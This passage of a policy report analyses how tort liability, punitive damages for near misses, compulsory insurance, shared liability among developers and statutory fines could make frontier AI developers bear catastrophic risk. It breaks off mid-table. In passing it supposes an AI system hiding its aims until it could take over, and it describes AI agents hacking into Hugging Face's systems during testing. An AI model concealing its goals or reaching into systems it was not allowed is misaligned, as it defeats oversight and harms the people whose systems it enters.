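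The largest change is to punitive damages, which American courts normally award only for malice or recklessness. A developer may have shown neither. Economists have long argued that punitive damages meant to deter shouldn't require either, since ordinary damages can be too low even when the defendant meant no harm. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), Polinsky and Shavell proposed raising damages to make up for wrongdoers who escape liability, but courts did not adopt their approach. In his forum post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil adds that judges could adopt strict liability for AI alone but could not easily drop the malice or recklessness requirement for AI alone, and that no precedent bases punitive damages on a disaster that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

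State legislatures could remove the requirement of malice, but the Constitution would still limit the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. The ratio in Weil's drug trial is 200 to 1. If the near miss in the running example did $10 million of harm, an award of $210 billion would be 21,000 times the compensation. A limit of nine to one would allow $90 million, which costs the developer $1.8 million in expectation. The near miss would have to do more than $23 billion of harm for the full award to fit within that limit.

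The best precedent for Weil is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993). The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages against an oil and gas company that had caused only $19,000 of actual loss, partly because its scheme could have done much more harm if it had worked. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. It added that the potential harm in its earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. In Weil's scheme, nearly all the potential harm would fall on people who weren't in the drug trial.

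Courts also compare punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct, and a $210 billion award would look extraordinary next to the $1 million maximum in California's frontier AI law. Weil suggests that a statute announcing the damages in advance could meet the Court's concern that companies need fair notice. Such a statute would do less to satisfy the rule in *Philip Morris*. A legislature might do better to create a civil penalty, payable to the state, for taking the risk, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

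The politics are difficult too. Weil told AXRP that state legislators often fear opposition from technology companies, and that laws on civil damages almost always reduce liability. He hopes lawmakers considering a ban or a pause will see his plan as the milder choice. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) opposed a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, which could have stopped states from adopting the plan.

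Even sympathetic campaigners may leave out the part that deals with uninsurable risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) outlines a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable, but only after a catastrophe such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. Weil's drug trial would fall below all these thresholds.

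### Disasters without warnings, and warnings without lawsuits

A system capable of causing a catastrophe might hide its aims until it could succeed, so there would be no near miss to sue over. Weil thinks many dangerous systems would reveal themselves earlier. One might try to take over before it was capable enough, or might care only about finishing its task and not mind getting caught afterwards. He also points out that the plan only requires developers to expect near misses, and would work best if they took enough care to prevent them all. He accepts that if near misses turn out to be unlikely, governments may need approval regulation, which bars developers from releasing a system until an authority accepts the evidence that it is safe.

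The July attack on Hugging Face suggests that at least some systems fail visibly before they cause a disaster. But Hugging Face decided not to sue, so a near miss doesn't always lead to a lawsuit. The probability in the formula should therefore be the chance of a near miss that ends in a paid judgment. If only one victim in five sued and won, a 2% chance of a near miss would mean a 0.4% chance of a paid judgment, which is too low to charge the full harm in the running example. The chance of winning billions of dollars in punitive damages would presumably persuade more victims to sue.

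Weil suggests that part of any punitive damages should go to an AI safety fund, so that a few victims don't receive the whole sum. This would encourage victims to settle. If the fund took 90%, they would keep only $21 billion of a $210 billion award. A private settlement of $30 billion would leave both victims and the developer better off, but the developer would pay only a seventh of what it should. To prevent this, a statute would have to give the fund its share of settlements, or a veto over them.

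Developers might also prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. Suppose the developer could spend $100 million training its system to avoid small, visible failures, cutting the chance of a near miss from 2% to 0.1% but leaving the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Its expected liability would fall from $5 billion to $1.6 billion, and the release would become worth $300 million to it. Weil acknowledges this danger in the forum discussion and proposes giving heavy weight to elasticity, so that punitive damages fall mainly on injuries whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. That would help a developer choose between fixing deception and fixing billing errors, but it wouldn't help here because the award needed after such a rare near miss would exceed what the company could pay.

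Punitive damages may not deter developers who think the risk is small. Weil mentions Yann LeCun, then at Meta, as an influential researcher who doubts that AI threatens human survival. If a developer expects a $210 billion award but puts the chance of a near miss at 0.2% and the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, it expects to lose $500 million and releases the system. Weil would require developers to buy insurance, partly because an insurer should be more cautious. The award might also come late and shrink on appeal. After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, and the Supreme Court cut this to about $500 million in 2008.

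### Benefits that nobody pays for

A developer that pays for all the harm it causes may still receive only part of the benefit it creates. Suppose the release in the running example would earn the developer $2 billion and also bring $4 billion of benefits to people who pay nothing, perhaps because the system finds security flaws in software that everyone uses. The total benefit of $6 billion would exceed the expected harm of $5 billion. But a developer that had to pay for all of that harm would not release the system, because it would earn only $2 billion.

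Ramakrishnan makes this objection to strict liability and prefers negligence, because a court deciding what was reasonable can consider benefits to everyone. To make negligence easier to prove, he would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone if that behaviour is close to a crime or clearly breaks legitimate expectations of safety. He would also extend the duty of care to some purely financial losses, which would help a company whose systems an agent had broken into. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), an earlier report he co-wrote for RAND, a research organisation, surveys the existing law.

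Weil replies that governments should pay for public benefits directly, through grants, prizes or tax credits. Excusing developers from liability is a poor substitute because it rewards the most dangerous release the most. In the example, the exemption would be worth $5 billion to a developer that took no precautions but only $1 billion to one that took them. Weil also argues that negligence requires only established precautions, whereas strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new ones. These arguments are good if the government pays the subsidy, which would have to be at least $3 billion in this case. If it doesn't, Ramakrishnan is right that the liability would block a useful release. His own solution is limited too, because a negligent developer can't pay $5 trillion any more than a careful one can, and he concludes that regulation before release is urgently needed.

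### Open weights and foreign developers

Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of a model whose weights Meta had published. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make this liability explicit for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes during the five years after release. However, a near miss would be less useful as a warning, because Meta couldn't withdraw the copies that other people already had. Weil sees no plausible claim when the harm is indirect. For example, a published model might help Chinese developers catch up, which might push OpenAI to hurry and release something dangerous, but the victims could not sue Meta for that. He thinks this may justify regulating open releases directly.

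Developers abroad would owe the same damages if they hurt people in the United States, but an American court would struggle to collect from a company with few American assets. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, though Weil concedes elsewhere that a treaty between the United States and China may not be feasible. Without one, a $210 billion award would threaten American developers far more than a Chinese company that publishes its model weights and earns nothing in the United States.

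## Who pays when the damage exceeds what the developer is worth?

In the running example, a disaster costs $5 trillion and the developer is worth $800 billion, so somebody else bears the other $4.2 trillion. Punitive damages for near misses might make the disaster less likely, but they wouldn't give its victims more money. The United States has faced a version of this problem with nuclear power since the 1950s. It responded with compulsory insurance, a levy on every reactor operator and a limit on what the industry owes. Several proposals for AI borrow from that system.

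### How nuclear operators share the bill

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of each nuclear site must buy $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If an accident causes more damage than that, every operator in the country pays part of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer adds about $15 billion, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total for both layers at $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge that operators may also have to pay.

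After a severe release of radiation, operators lose most of their legal defences. In return, the industry owes nothing above the limit. Congress would decide whether to pay the rest, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. The shortfall could be large. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

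The second layer also protects operators from sudden ruin, because none of them pays more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. At that rate, collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years. The second layer has never paid out, because no American accident has exhausted the first. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and they eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The Act has worked well for a moderate accident, but nobody knows how well it would work for a very large one.

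Supporters value the guaranteed compensation. Critics call the limit a subsidy, because operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents they might cause.

### A capped liability for AI developers

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed similar rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of weapon involved or the infrastructure affected. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, would probably fall below any damage threshold but might count as a dangerous technical failure.

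The developer's liability for these events would be strict and exclusive, so victims could not sue anyone else, such as the company using the system. This would reduce litigation and let insurers concentrate their money on a single policy. But a hospital that switched off a safeguard would owe its patients nothing if a critical occurrence followed, so it would have less reason to leave the safeguard on. Trout expects this to matter less as systems become more autonomous and their users have less control over them.

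Finally, the law would limit the developer's liability and require insurance to cover it. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a limit, and that bankruptcy limits liability anyway. The limit should therefore be well above what the developer could pay on its own. He also thinks that raising the limit much beyond an illustrative figure of about $200 billion would reduce AI development without making it more careful.

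The next table applies different limits to the running example. The last column shows how much expected liability the developer would avoid by spending $300 million on precautions that cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.02%.

| Limit on liability | Share of the $5 trillion loss | Expected payment | Saving from precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16.3 billion (the nuclear total) | 0.3% | $16.3 million | $13 million |
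| $200 billion | 4% | $200 million | $160 million |
| None, but the developer is worth $800 billion | 16% | $800 million | $640 million |

With the nuclear limit, the developer's expected payment falls by 98% and the precautions are not worth buying. They become worthwhile only when the limit reaches $375 billion, so in this example a $200 billion limit is too low to make the developer take more care. $200 billion is also no longer well above what the largest developers are worth. For them, a limit at that level would reduce the liability they already have.

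Compulsory insurance doesn't automatically make up the difference. An insurer that agreed with the developer about the risk would charge $16.3 million plus its costs and profit, and would have no more reason than the developer to pay for $300 million of precautions. Insurance would help if the developer underestimated the risk, because the premium would reflect the insurer's estimate instead. Trout considers this a major advantage, since the company that most underestimates the danger may also move fastest.

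Insurers also charge extra for uncertainty, and a single $16.3 billion claim could ruin many of them. They might therefore demand precautions that their expected loss alone wouldn't justify. Under a low limit, most of the deterrence would have to come from this fear of ruin.

### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can make customers less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) asks when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect. Trout was by then working for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

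He thinks insurers can help most where customers would otherwise take too little care, which is more likely when accidents are rare and severe and harm outsiders. Insurers also make more effort when they have a few large customers and a lot of money at stake. They do better if they specialise in one industry or are owned by their customers (mutuals). A single dominant insurer has more reason to pay for safety research, because competitors can't copy the research and undercut the insurer's price. Liability should also be clear and strict. Otherwise the cheapest way to reduce claims may be to help customers win lawsuits. Some insurers, for example, have coached employers on how to avoid being sued for discrimination rather than on how to prevent it.

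American car insurers jointly funded crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. In one study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer, but those drivers had volunteered and were safer than average to begin with. In studies of pollution insurance, cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for large oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm.

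Nuclear insurance is a closer comparison. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of cover, employs engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000. Later accident data were closer to the insurers' figure. The insurers may have been partly lucky, since a premium with a large margin for uncertainty looks like a pessimistic forecast. The pool's maximum cover has also barely increased since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

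Insurers have done less well with dangers they hadn't thought about. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped with Covid-19, but business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Cyber insurers remained profitable in 2017 even though the NotPetya attack cost them about $3 billion. However, many of their policies exclude or limit catastrophic losses.

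Trout concludes that insurers could considerably reduce the risk from frontier AI, but only if governments intervene. He no longer thinks developers' inability to pay is the main reason intervention is needed. He finds that companies like Alphabet and Microsoft could easily pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, although some startups could not. Racing between developers, overconfident founders and the temptation to let other companies protect the industry's reputation seem to him more important.

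The $20 billion test makes sense for deciding what insurance can do, but a $5 trillion disaster would be 250 times as large. All American property and casualty insurers hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus capital. If they spent all of it on this one disaster, they would cover about 22% of the damage.

### What insurers were selling

In late 2025, most AI developers had some insurance, but little of it mentioned AI. Policies for professional errors might pay if an AI agent made a bad financial transaction, and general liability policies might pay if an AI system in a physical product injured someone. According to Trout, brokers expected such policies to cover most of the losses seen so far, including those from false statements and copyright claims. But these policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover many of the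 worst AI disasters.

Insurers were also starting to exclude ordinary AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

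Other insurers saw a new market. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began working through Armilla, a Canadian startup, to cover losses from faulty chatbots. These products are better suited to a business whose chatbot gives customers bad information than to a developer whose model might cause a disaster.

The developers themselves had little insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a single copyright settlement that year.

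Trout learned from insurers that a policy of a few hundred million dollars for catastrophic AI risk might cost 6–10% of its limit each year. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05–0.5%, and the average single-reactor site pays the nuclear pool about 0.2%. He expects the market to fail for policies much above $500 million. Nobody appears willing to insure the full nuclear total of $16.3 billion, but at 6–10% that policy would cost between $1 billion and $1.6 billion a year, which would deter far more releases than charging developers the expected loss of $16.3 million.

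He would therefore require the few companies at the frontier to carry at least $2 billion of insurance for named catastrophes, with no exclusions for attacks on infrastructure or for biological and chemical weapons. A developer could not satisfy the rule with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would have little reason to challenge the parent's decisions. Governments would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, and would threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers refused.

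This seems better than requiring every AI business to hold a $100 million policy full of exclusions. A $2 billion policy would still pay only 0.04% of the loss in the running example, so its main value would be to give an outsider money at stake and a right to inspect. The mutual could use its members' engineers to assess other members' systems. But if a few developers owned it, they might agree to keep inspections easy and premiums low. Trout would require a high financial strength rating to discourage underpricing, but ratings agencies would have no better data on AI disasters than anyone else.

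### Making rivals pay

The second nuclear layer makes every operator pay for one operator's accident. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes the same for AI, but without a fixed limit. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for it, the other frontier developers would cover the rest. American states already run a similar system for insurance companies, in which the remaining insurers help pay a failed insurer's customers.

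Suppose there are five developers, each worth $800 billion, and one of them causes the $5 trillion disaster. It pays everything it has, which leaves the other four owing $1.05 trillion each. They could pay only $800 billion each, so victims would receive $4 trillion in total. In practice victims would probably get much less, because a disaster on this scale would also reduce the value of the other four companies. Forcing all of them into bankruptcy at once might also be politically impossible.

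Under the rule, the first developer would still expect to pay $0.8 billion. But its release would now also cost each rival an expected $0.8 billion, or $3.2 billion in total, while the developer expects to gain only $1.2 billion. The rivals therefore have good reason to stop it. They could refuse to share technology, demand an outside audit or even pay the developer to wait.

They also have a reason to leave the work to one another. If a proper inspection cost $1 billion, the four would gain by splitting the bill, but none of them would pay for it alone. Trout doubts that shared liability is enough, because of what happened in the nuclear industry. Congress made nuclear operators responsible for one another's accidents in 1975, but the operators didn't create an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Four years is a short test, but nuclear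 operators had fewer obstacles to cooperation than AI developers do, because most American utilities had local monopolies and lost little by helping each other.

The body they eventually created, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, shows what mutual policing can achieve. It inspected plants and shared good practice, and its warnings to a utility's board and the nuclear regulator once led to the removal of two senior executives. Operators were more willing to cooperate because they faced the threat of government action and knew that another accident could destroy public support for all of them.

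AI developers might use the same powers to suppress competition. Suppose a new model carries only $50 million of expected harm but would take $500 million of sales from each rival. The rivals could delay it by claiming it was unsafe. Friedman thinks courts would probably allow genuine safety agreements under existing antitrust law, but he suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. A narrow exemption would be safer. It would let developers share test results and safety methods and report concerns about one another, while a public authority kept the power to stop a release.

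Friedman would have riskier rivals pay a larger share of the bill, estimating their risk from computing power, model size and AI revenue. Like a tax on computing power, this formula would reward companies for being small rather than safe.

He also considers making rivals pay before the responsible company has run out of money, in case that company is close to an important safety discovery. If rivals started paying once damages passed $100 billion, the developer's expected payment in the running example would fall from $0.8 billion to $0.1 billion, plus any share of the excess it still owed. Treating the rivals' money as a loan would restore some of the incentive, but only if the company survived to repay it.

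### Capital reserves

The former banker who preferred bank-style capital rules to fines has sketched such rules for AI. A developer would set aside 1–3% of its revenue from a narrow system whose outputs software could mostly verify, 5–10% from a general model that had passed outside tests, and 20–35% or more from a powerful autonomous model whose reasoning nobody could check.

If the $2 billion in the running example were revenue, a reserve at the highest of these rates would hold $700 million, or 0.014% of the $5 trillion loss. A bank seldom loses more than it lent, whereas an AI system can do thousands of times more damage than the revenue it brings in. The reserve would mostly help with smaller claims against startups, and only if the law protected the money from other creditors.

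The rule might still reward safety, because a developer could reduce its reserve by improving its system. But the reserve belongs to the company, which loses only what it could have earned by using the money elsewhere. Suppose it could have earned 10% a year. Cutting the rate from 35% to 5% would free $600 million and so save the developer $60 million a year. At that rate, the $300 million of precautions would take five years to pay for themselves, and most frontier models become outdated much sooner.

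Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Insurers inspect the companies they cover, but a cash reserve involves no inspection, so the authority that set it would have to inspect developers itself and choose its measure carefully. Software can check a calculation or some properties of a computer program, but there is no formal proof that advice to a patient is harmless. A developer might also improve its score by answering millions of easy arithmetic questions.

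### The government's share

Of these schemes, only the most optimistic version of shared liability covers more than a small part of a $5 trillion loss. If the government paid the rest, it would cost almost $15,000 per American. Developers who expected the government to pay would have even less reason to prevent the disaster.

Trout has argued that the government should charge for this protection in advance, as an insurer of last resort. If private insurance paid the first $16.3 billion, the government would be covering about $4.98 trillion, and at a 0.1% risk the premium would be $4.98 billion. This is nearly the same charge as the $5 billion Pigouvian tax, and setting it requires the same estimate of the risk. He suggests that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might eventually help with that estimate, but accepts that they need much more work. People who bet correctly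 on a catastrophe also might never be able to collect their winnings.

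## Which fines and liability rules have legislators adopted or proposed?

No legislature appears to charge AI developers a premium like that. Most of the fines that legislators have adopted are for breaking safety rules, such as a duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident. A developer can owe such a fine even if nobody has been hurt, and can avoid it by following the rules even if its system causes a disaster. Liability for harm instead depends on the victim's loss. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists fines and liability among the ways to make companies bear the cost of AI harms, and notes that victims will mostly have to sue under existing laws because new federal ones are moving slowly.

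A few enacted laws address liability for harm. The EU's revised product liability rules make ordinary claims easier to win, as does a California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Another California law lets people injured by violations of its rules for companion chatbots sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. None of these laws was written for catastrophes caused by frontier models. Three other laws address the largest risks, but they rely on fines for breaking rules.

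### Three laws with fines

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, Article 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may owe a fine | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Any provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | Document the model and, if it poses systemic risk, test it, reduce the risk and report serious incidents |
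| Trigger | A missing document or report, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or a breach of the developer's own framework | Similar to California's | An intentional or negligent breach, false information, or refusing the regulator access to the model |
| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
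| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Fines possible from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

Under *§ 22757.15* of the California Business and Professions Code (2025), the fine depends on how severe the violation is. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. This definition determines what developers must plan for. Causing such a catastrophe isn't itself a violation, so a developer that published everything required, followed its framework and reported the disaster on time would owe nothing under SB 53.

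The developer also writes the framework it has to follow. It can owe a fine for skipping a test it promised to run before every release, but probably not for skipping one it never promised. Vague promises are therefore safer for the company than specific ones, although SB 53 requires the framework to cover certain subjects, such as how the developer assesses catastrophic risks and responds to incidents.

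The $500 million revenue threshold creates another gap. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors could train a frontier model before it had sold anything. It would have some duties under SB 53, but the penalty clause would not apply to it. The EU avoids this problem because its cap on fines is at least €15 million, whatever the developer's revenue.

Both American laws became weaker during the legislative process. According to a California Assembly analysis, changes to SB 53 included exempting misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and limiting some categories of critical incident to those that actually cause harm. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's legislature originally approved penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then agreed with Governor Kathy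 Hochul to reduce them to $1 million and $3 million.

As far as public reports show, no developer had paid a fine under SB 53 or Article 101 by early December 2026. New York's law had not yet taken effect. The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, claims that come from older laws not written for AI, rather than from SB 53. This makes sense because the state mainly objects to how OpenAI tested its models, and SB 53 has no general rule against careless testing.

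### What the maximum means to a large developer

Suppose a developer has a revenue run rate of $47 billion. A $1 million fine is about 0.002% of that, or 11 minutes of revenue. Even if the developer received the maximum fine for each of 80 unreported incidents, it would pay only $80 million, or 0.17%. A fine at the EU's 3% rate would be about $1.4 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

Companies usually calculate a run rate by multiplying a recent month's revenue by 12, whereas Article 101 uses turnover in the previous financial year. The two figures can be very different for a fast-growing company. If the same developer had turnover of only $10 billion in the previous year, its maximum fine would be $300 million.

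Regulators also rarely impose the maximum. In 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion, then a record under EU privacy law. The fine was about 1% of Meta's turnover, and the law allowed 4%. If the Commission fined an AI developer with $47 billion of turnover at the same 1% rate, the fine would be $470 million.

A fine this small can still matter, because a fine for skipping a precaution only has to cost the company more, on average, than the precaution would, even if that is less than the harm. A maximum of $1 million might persuade a developer to file a report that takes its staff a week to write, but it can't make a $300 million safety programme worthwhile. American penalties of this size probably work mainly through publicity and the risk that investors or claimants in later lawsuits will use the violation against the company.

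California may also hesitate to raise its penalties because it depends on the AI industry, though this did not stop its attorney general from suing OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

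### The penalty California rejected

SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, would have set penalties that rose with the cost of training a model. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation. The attorney general could also have sought damages. For the least expensive models covered, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million, the same amounts that New York first approved.

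Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to basic functions, regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

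The first objection is partly valid against a penalty based on computing cost, for the same reason that computing power is a poor basis for a tax. However, SB 53 also applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and Newsom signed it a year later, after legislators had dropped the general duty of care and most of the potential penalty. The developer in the running example, with its $1 billion of computing, would have faced a maximum penalty of $100 million for a first violation under SB 1047, which is 100 times the maximum under SB 53.

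### Bills before Congress

The Trump administration opposes new AI safeguards but supports making developers pay for harm under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks support this approach, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). On 9 October the government's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately or face consequences, which it didn't specify. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak to make developers pay for harm. Several members of Congress have proposed changing those laws.

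**The CLAIM Act.** On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. It would make it easier for people harmed by AI agents to sue the developers for damages (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). This includes third parties (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), who bear most of the externality and have no contract with the developer. How much the bill would help victims depends on the standard of fault and the available defences. A discussion draft comes before a formal bill, and sponsors often change such terms after hearing from companies and victims.

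Trahan has also worked on a draft that relies on penalties, the Great American AI Act. According to her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it would make large developers publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and accept outside audits, with civil penalties for failing to do so. The two drafts could complement each other, because audits and incident reports would give victims evidence they otherwise lack.

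Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the **AI Agent Accountability Act** around 1 October. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an AI agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that it knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop attempted or completed offences, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

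This would remove the biggest obstacle to using the hacking law against OpenAI, which is that probably nobody there intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so it could hardly deny knowing they could hack. Its main defence would be that its safeguards were reasonable, and the dispute would centre on that, as in a negligence case. The bill would presumably let hacking victims recover their investigation and repair costs from more defendants, but it would not help people harmed in other ways.

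Murphy wants executives to face prison for the harm their products do. The threat of prison could deter managers even if their company couldn't pay damages. It could also make them reluctant to investigate an agent's abilities, though the words "had reason to know" reduce the benefit of not investigating. Hawley opposes giving AI companies an antitrust exemption to work together. Without one, developers would find it harder to police one another under a shared-liability scheme.

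Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced the broader *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill would treat AI systems as products and give victims four ways to hold developers liable. Victims could prove careless design, a careless failure to warn, or a broken promise about the product. Developers would also be strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when they sold or distributed it, including when someone misused it in a foreseeable way.

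The bill defines a product's design to include its training, its testing and its "unexpected skills or behaviors". A developer therefore couldn't escape liability just by arguing that nobody had designed the behaviour. A court could infer a defect from the incident itself if such incidents ordinarily result from defects, which would help victims who can't explain what happened inside a model. The bill also counts financial loss as harm, which avoids a major limit of negligence law.

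To win a claim of careless design, victims would have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill states this requirement only for the negligence claim, so a court that read the text literally might let victims avoid it by choosing strict liability. Developers could defend themselves by showing that a customer's unauthorised change was the sole cause of the harm. If accused of failing to warn, they could argue that the danger was unforeseeable or obvious, though the bill presumes that a danger isn't obvious to a child.

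The bill would let individuals, groups of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general sue. It doesn't list companies, although its headings refer to harm to businesses, so Hugging Face might have to rely on an attorney general or on existing law. The remedies are injunctions, compensation and legal costs, plus civil penalties if the US attorney general sues. The bill doesn't mention punitive damages, so it would not create Weil's charge for near misses.

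If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could instead sue the business that had deployed the system. This would encourage customers to check a developer's finances and safety record before buying. But it seems harsh on a hospital that used a model exactly as the developer intended. The hospital could seek repayment from the developer, though that right would be worth little if the developer were bankrupt.

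Bexis (2025), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, objects that the bill's findings treat AI companies as responsible for harm to teenagers before any court has decided a chatbot case. This criticism applies less to the bill's rules, which would still require a victim to prove causation.

Another draft, the Trump America AI Act, would give developers and the businesses using their systems a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The FRONTIER Act and a draft that Anthropic is circulating deal more with releasing dangerous models than with compensating victims. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported in October that Congress had not passed a federal AI law and was out of session until after the midterm elections. None of these proposals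 appears to have become law by early December. Any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### New Jersey's chatbot bill

New Jersey's A5607 has longer to pass, because the state's legislative session runs until January 2028. Legislators introduced it on 5 October 2026, and it cleared its first Assembly committee two weeks later. It then went to the Appropriations Committee, and there is no public sign that it had become law by December.

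The New Jersey bill has the strictest liability standard of the four. A company that provides a chatbot would be liable for any injury to a user from using it, even if the company had taken all reasonable care. Landes explains in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* that the company would be liable even if the user had no direct contract with it. An injured user would still have to show that the chatbot caused the injury. The bill would require companies to keep conversation records, generally for no more than two years, which should help users show this.

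Under the bill, the state attorney general could seek a civil penalty of $5,000 for each violation, and users harmed by certain privacy violations could claim the greater of their actual losses or $5,000 per violation. If a million users each had one such claim, the total would be $5 billion. By contrast, a developer that failed to report a loss of control would owe at most $1 million under SB 53. A court might reduce the $5 billion as excessive, but penalties can grow much larger when they apply separately to every user. Scott Christie, a lawyer, warned that a single case could cost a company hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars without proof of harm. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, supports the bill because it doubts that chatbot companies will voluntarily put safety before profit.

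However, the strict liability protects only users. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help build a weapon, the weapon's victims would have no claim under this provision.

### Would any of these rules change the release?

In the running example, the release earns $2 billion, and spending $300 million on precautions would cut the risk of disaster from 0.1% to 0.02%. The next table assumes that the developer knows the risk, is worth $800 billion, has turnover of $47 billion and faces no other liability.

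| Rule | Gain without precautions | Gain with precautions | Does it take them? |
|---|---|---|---|
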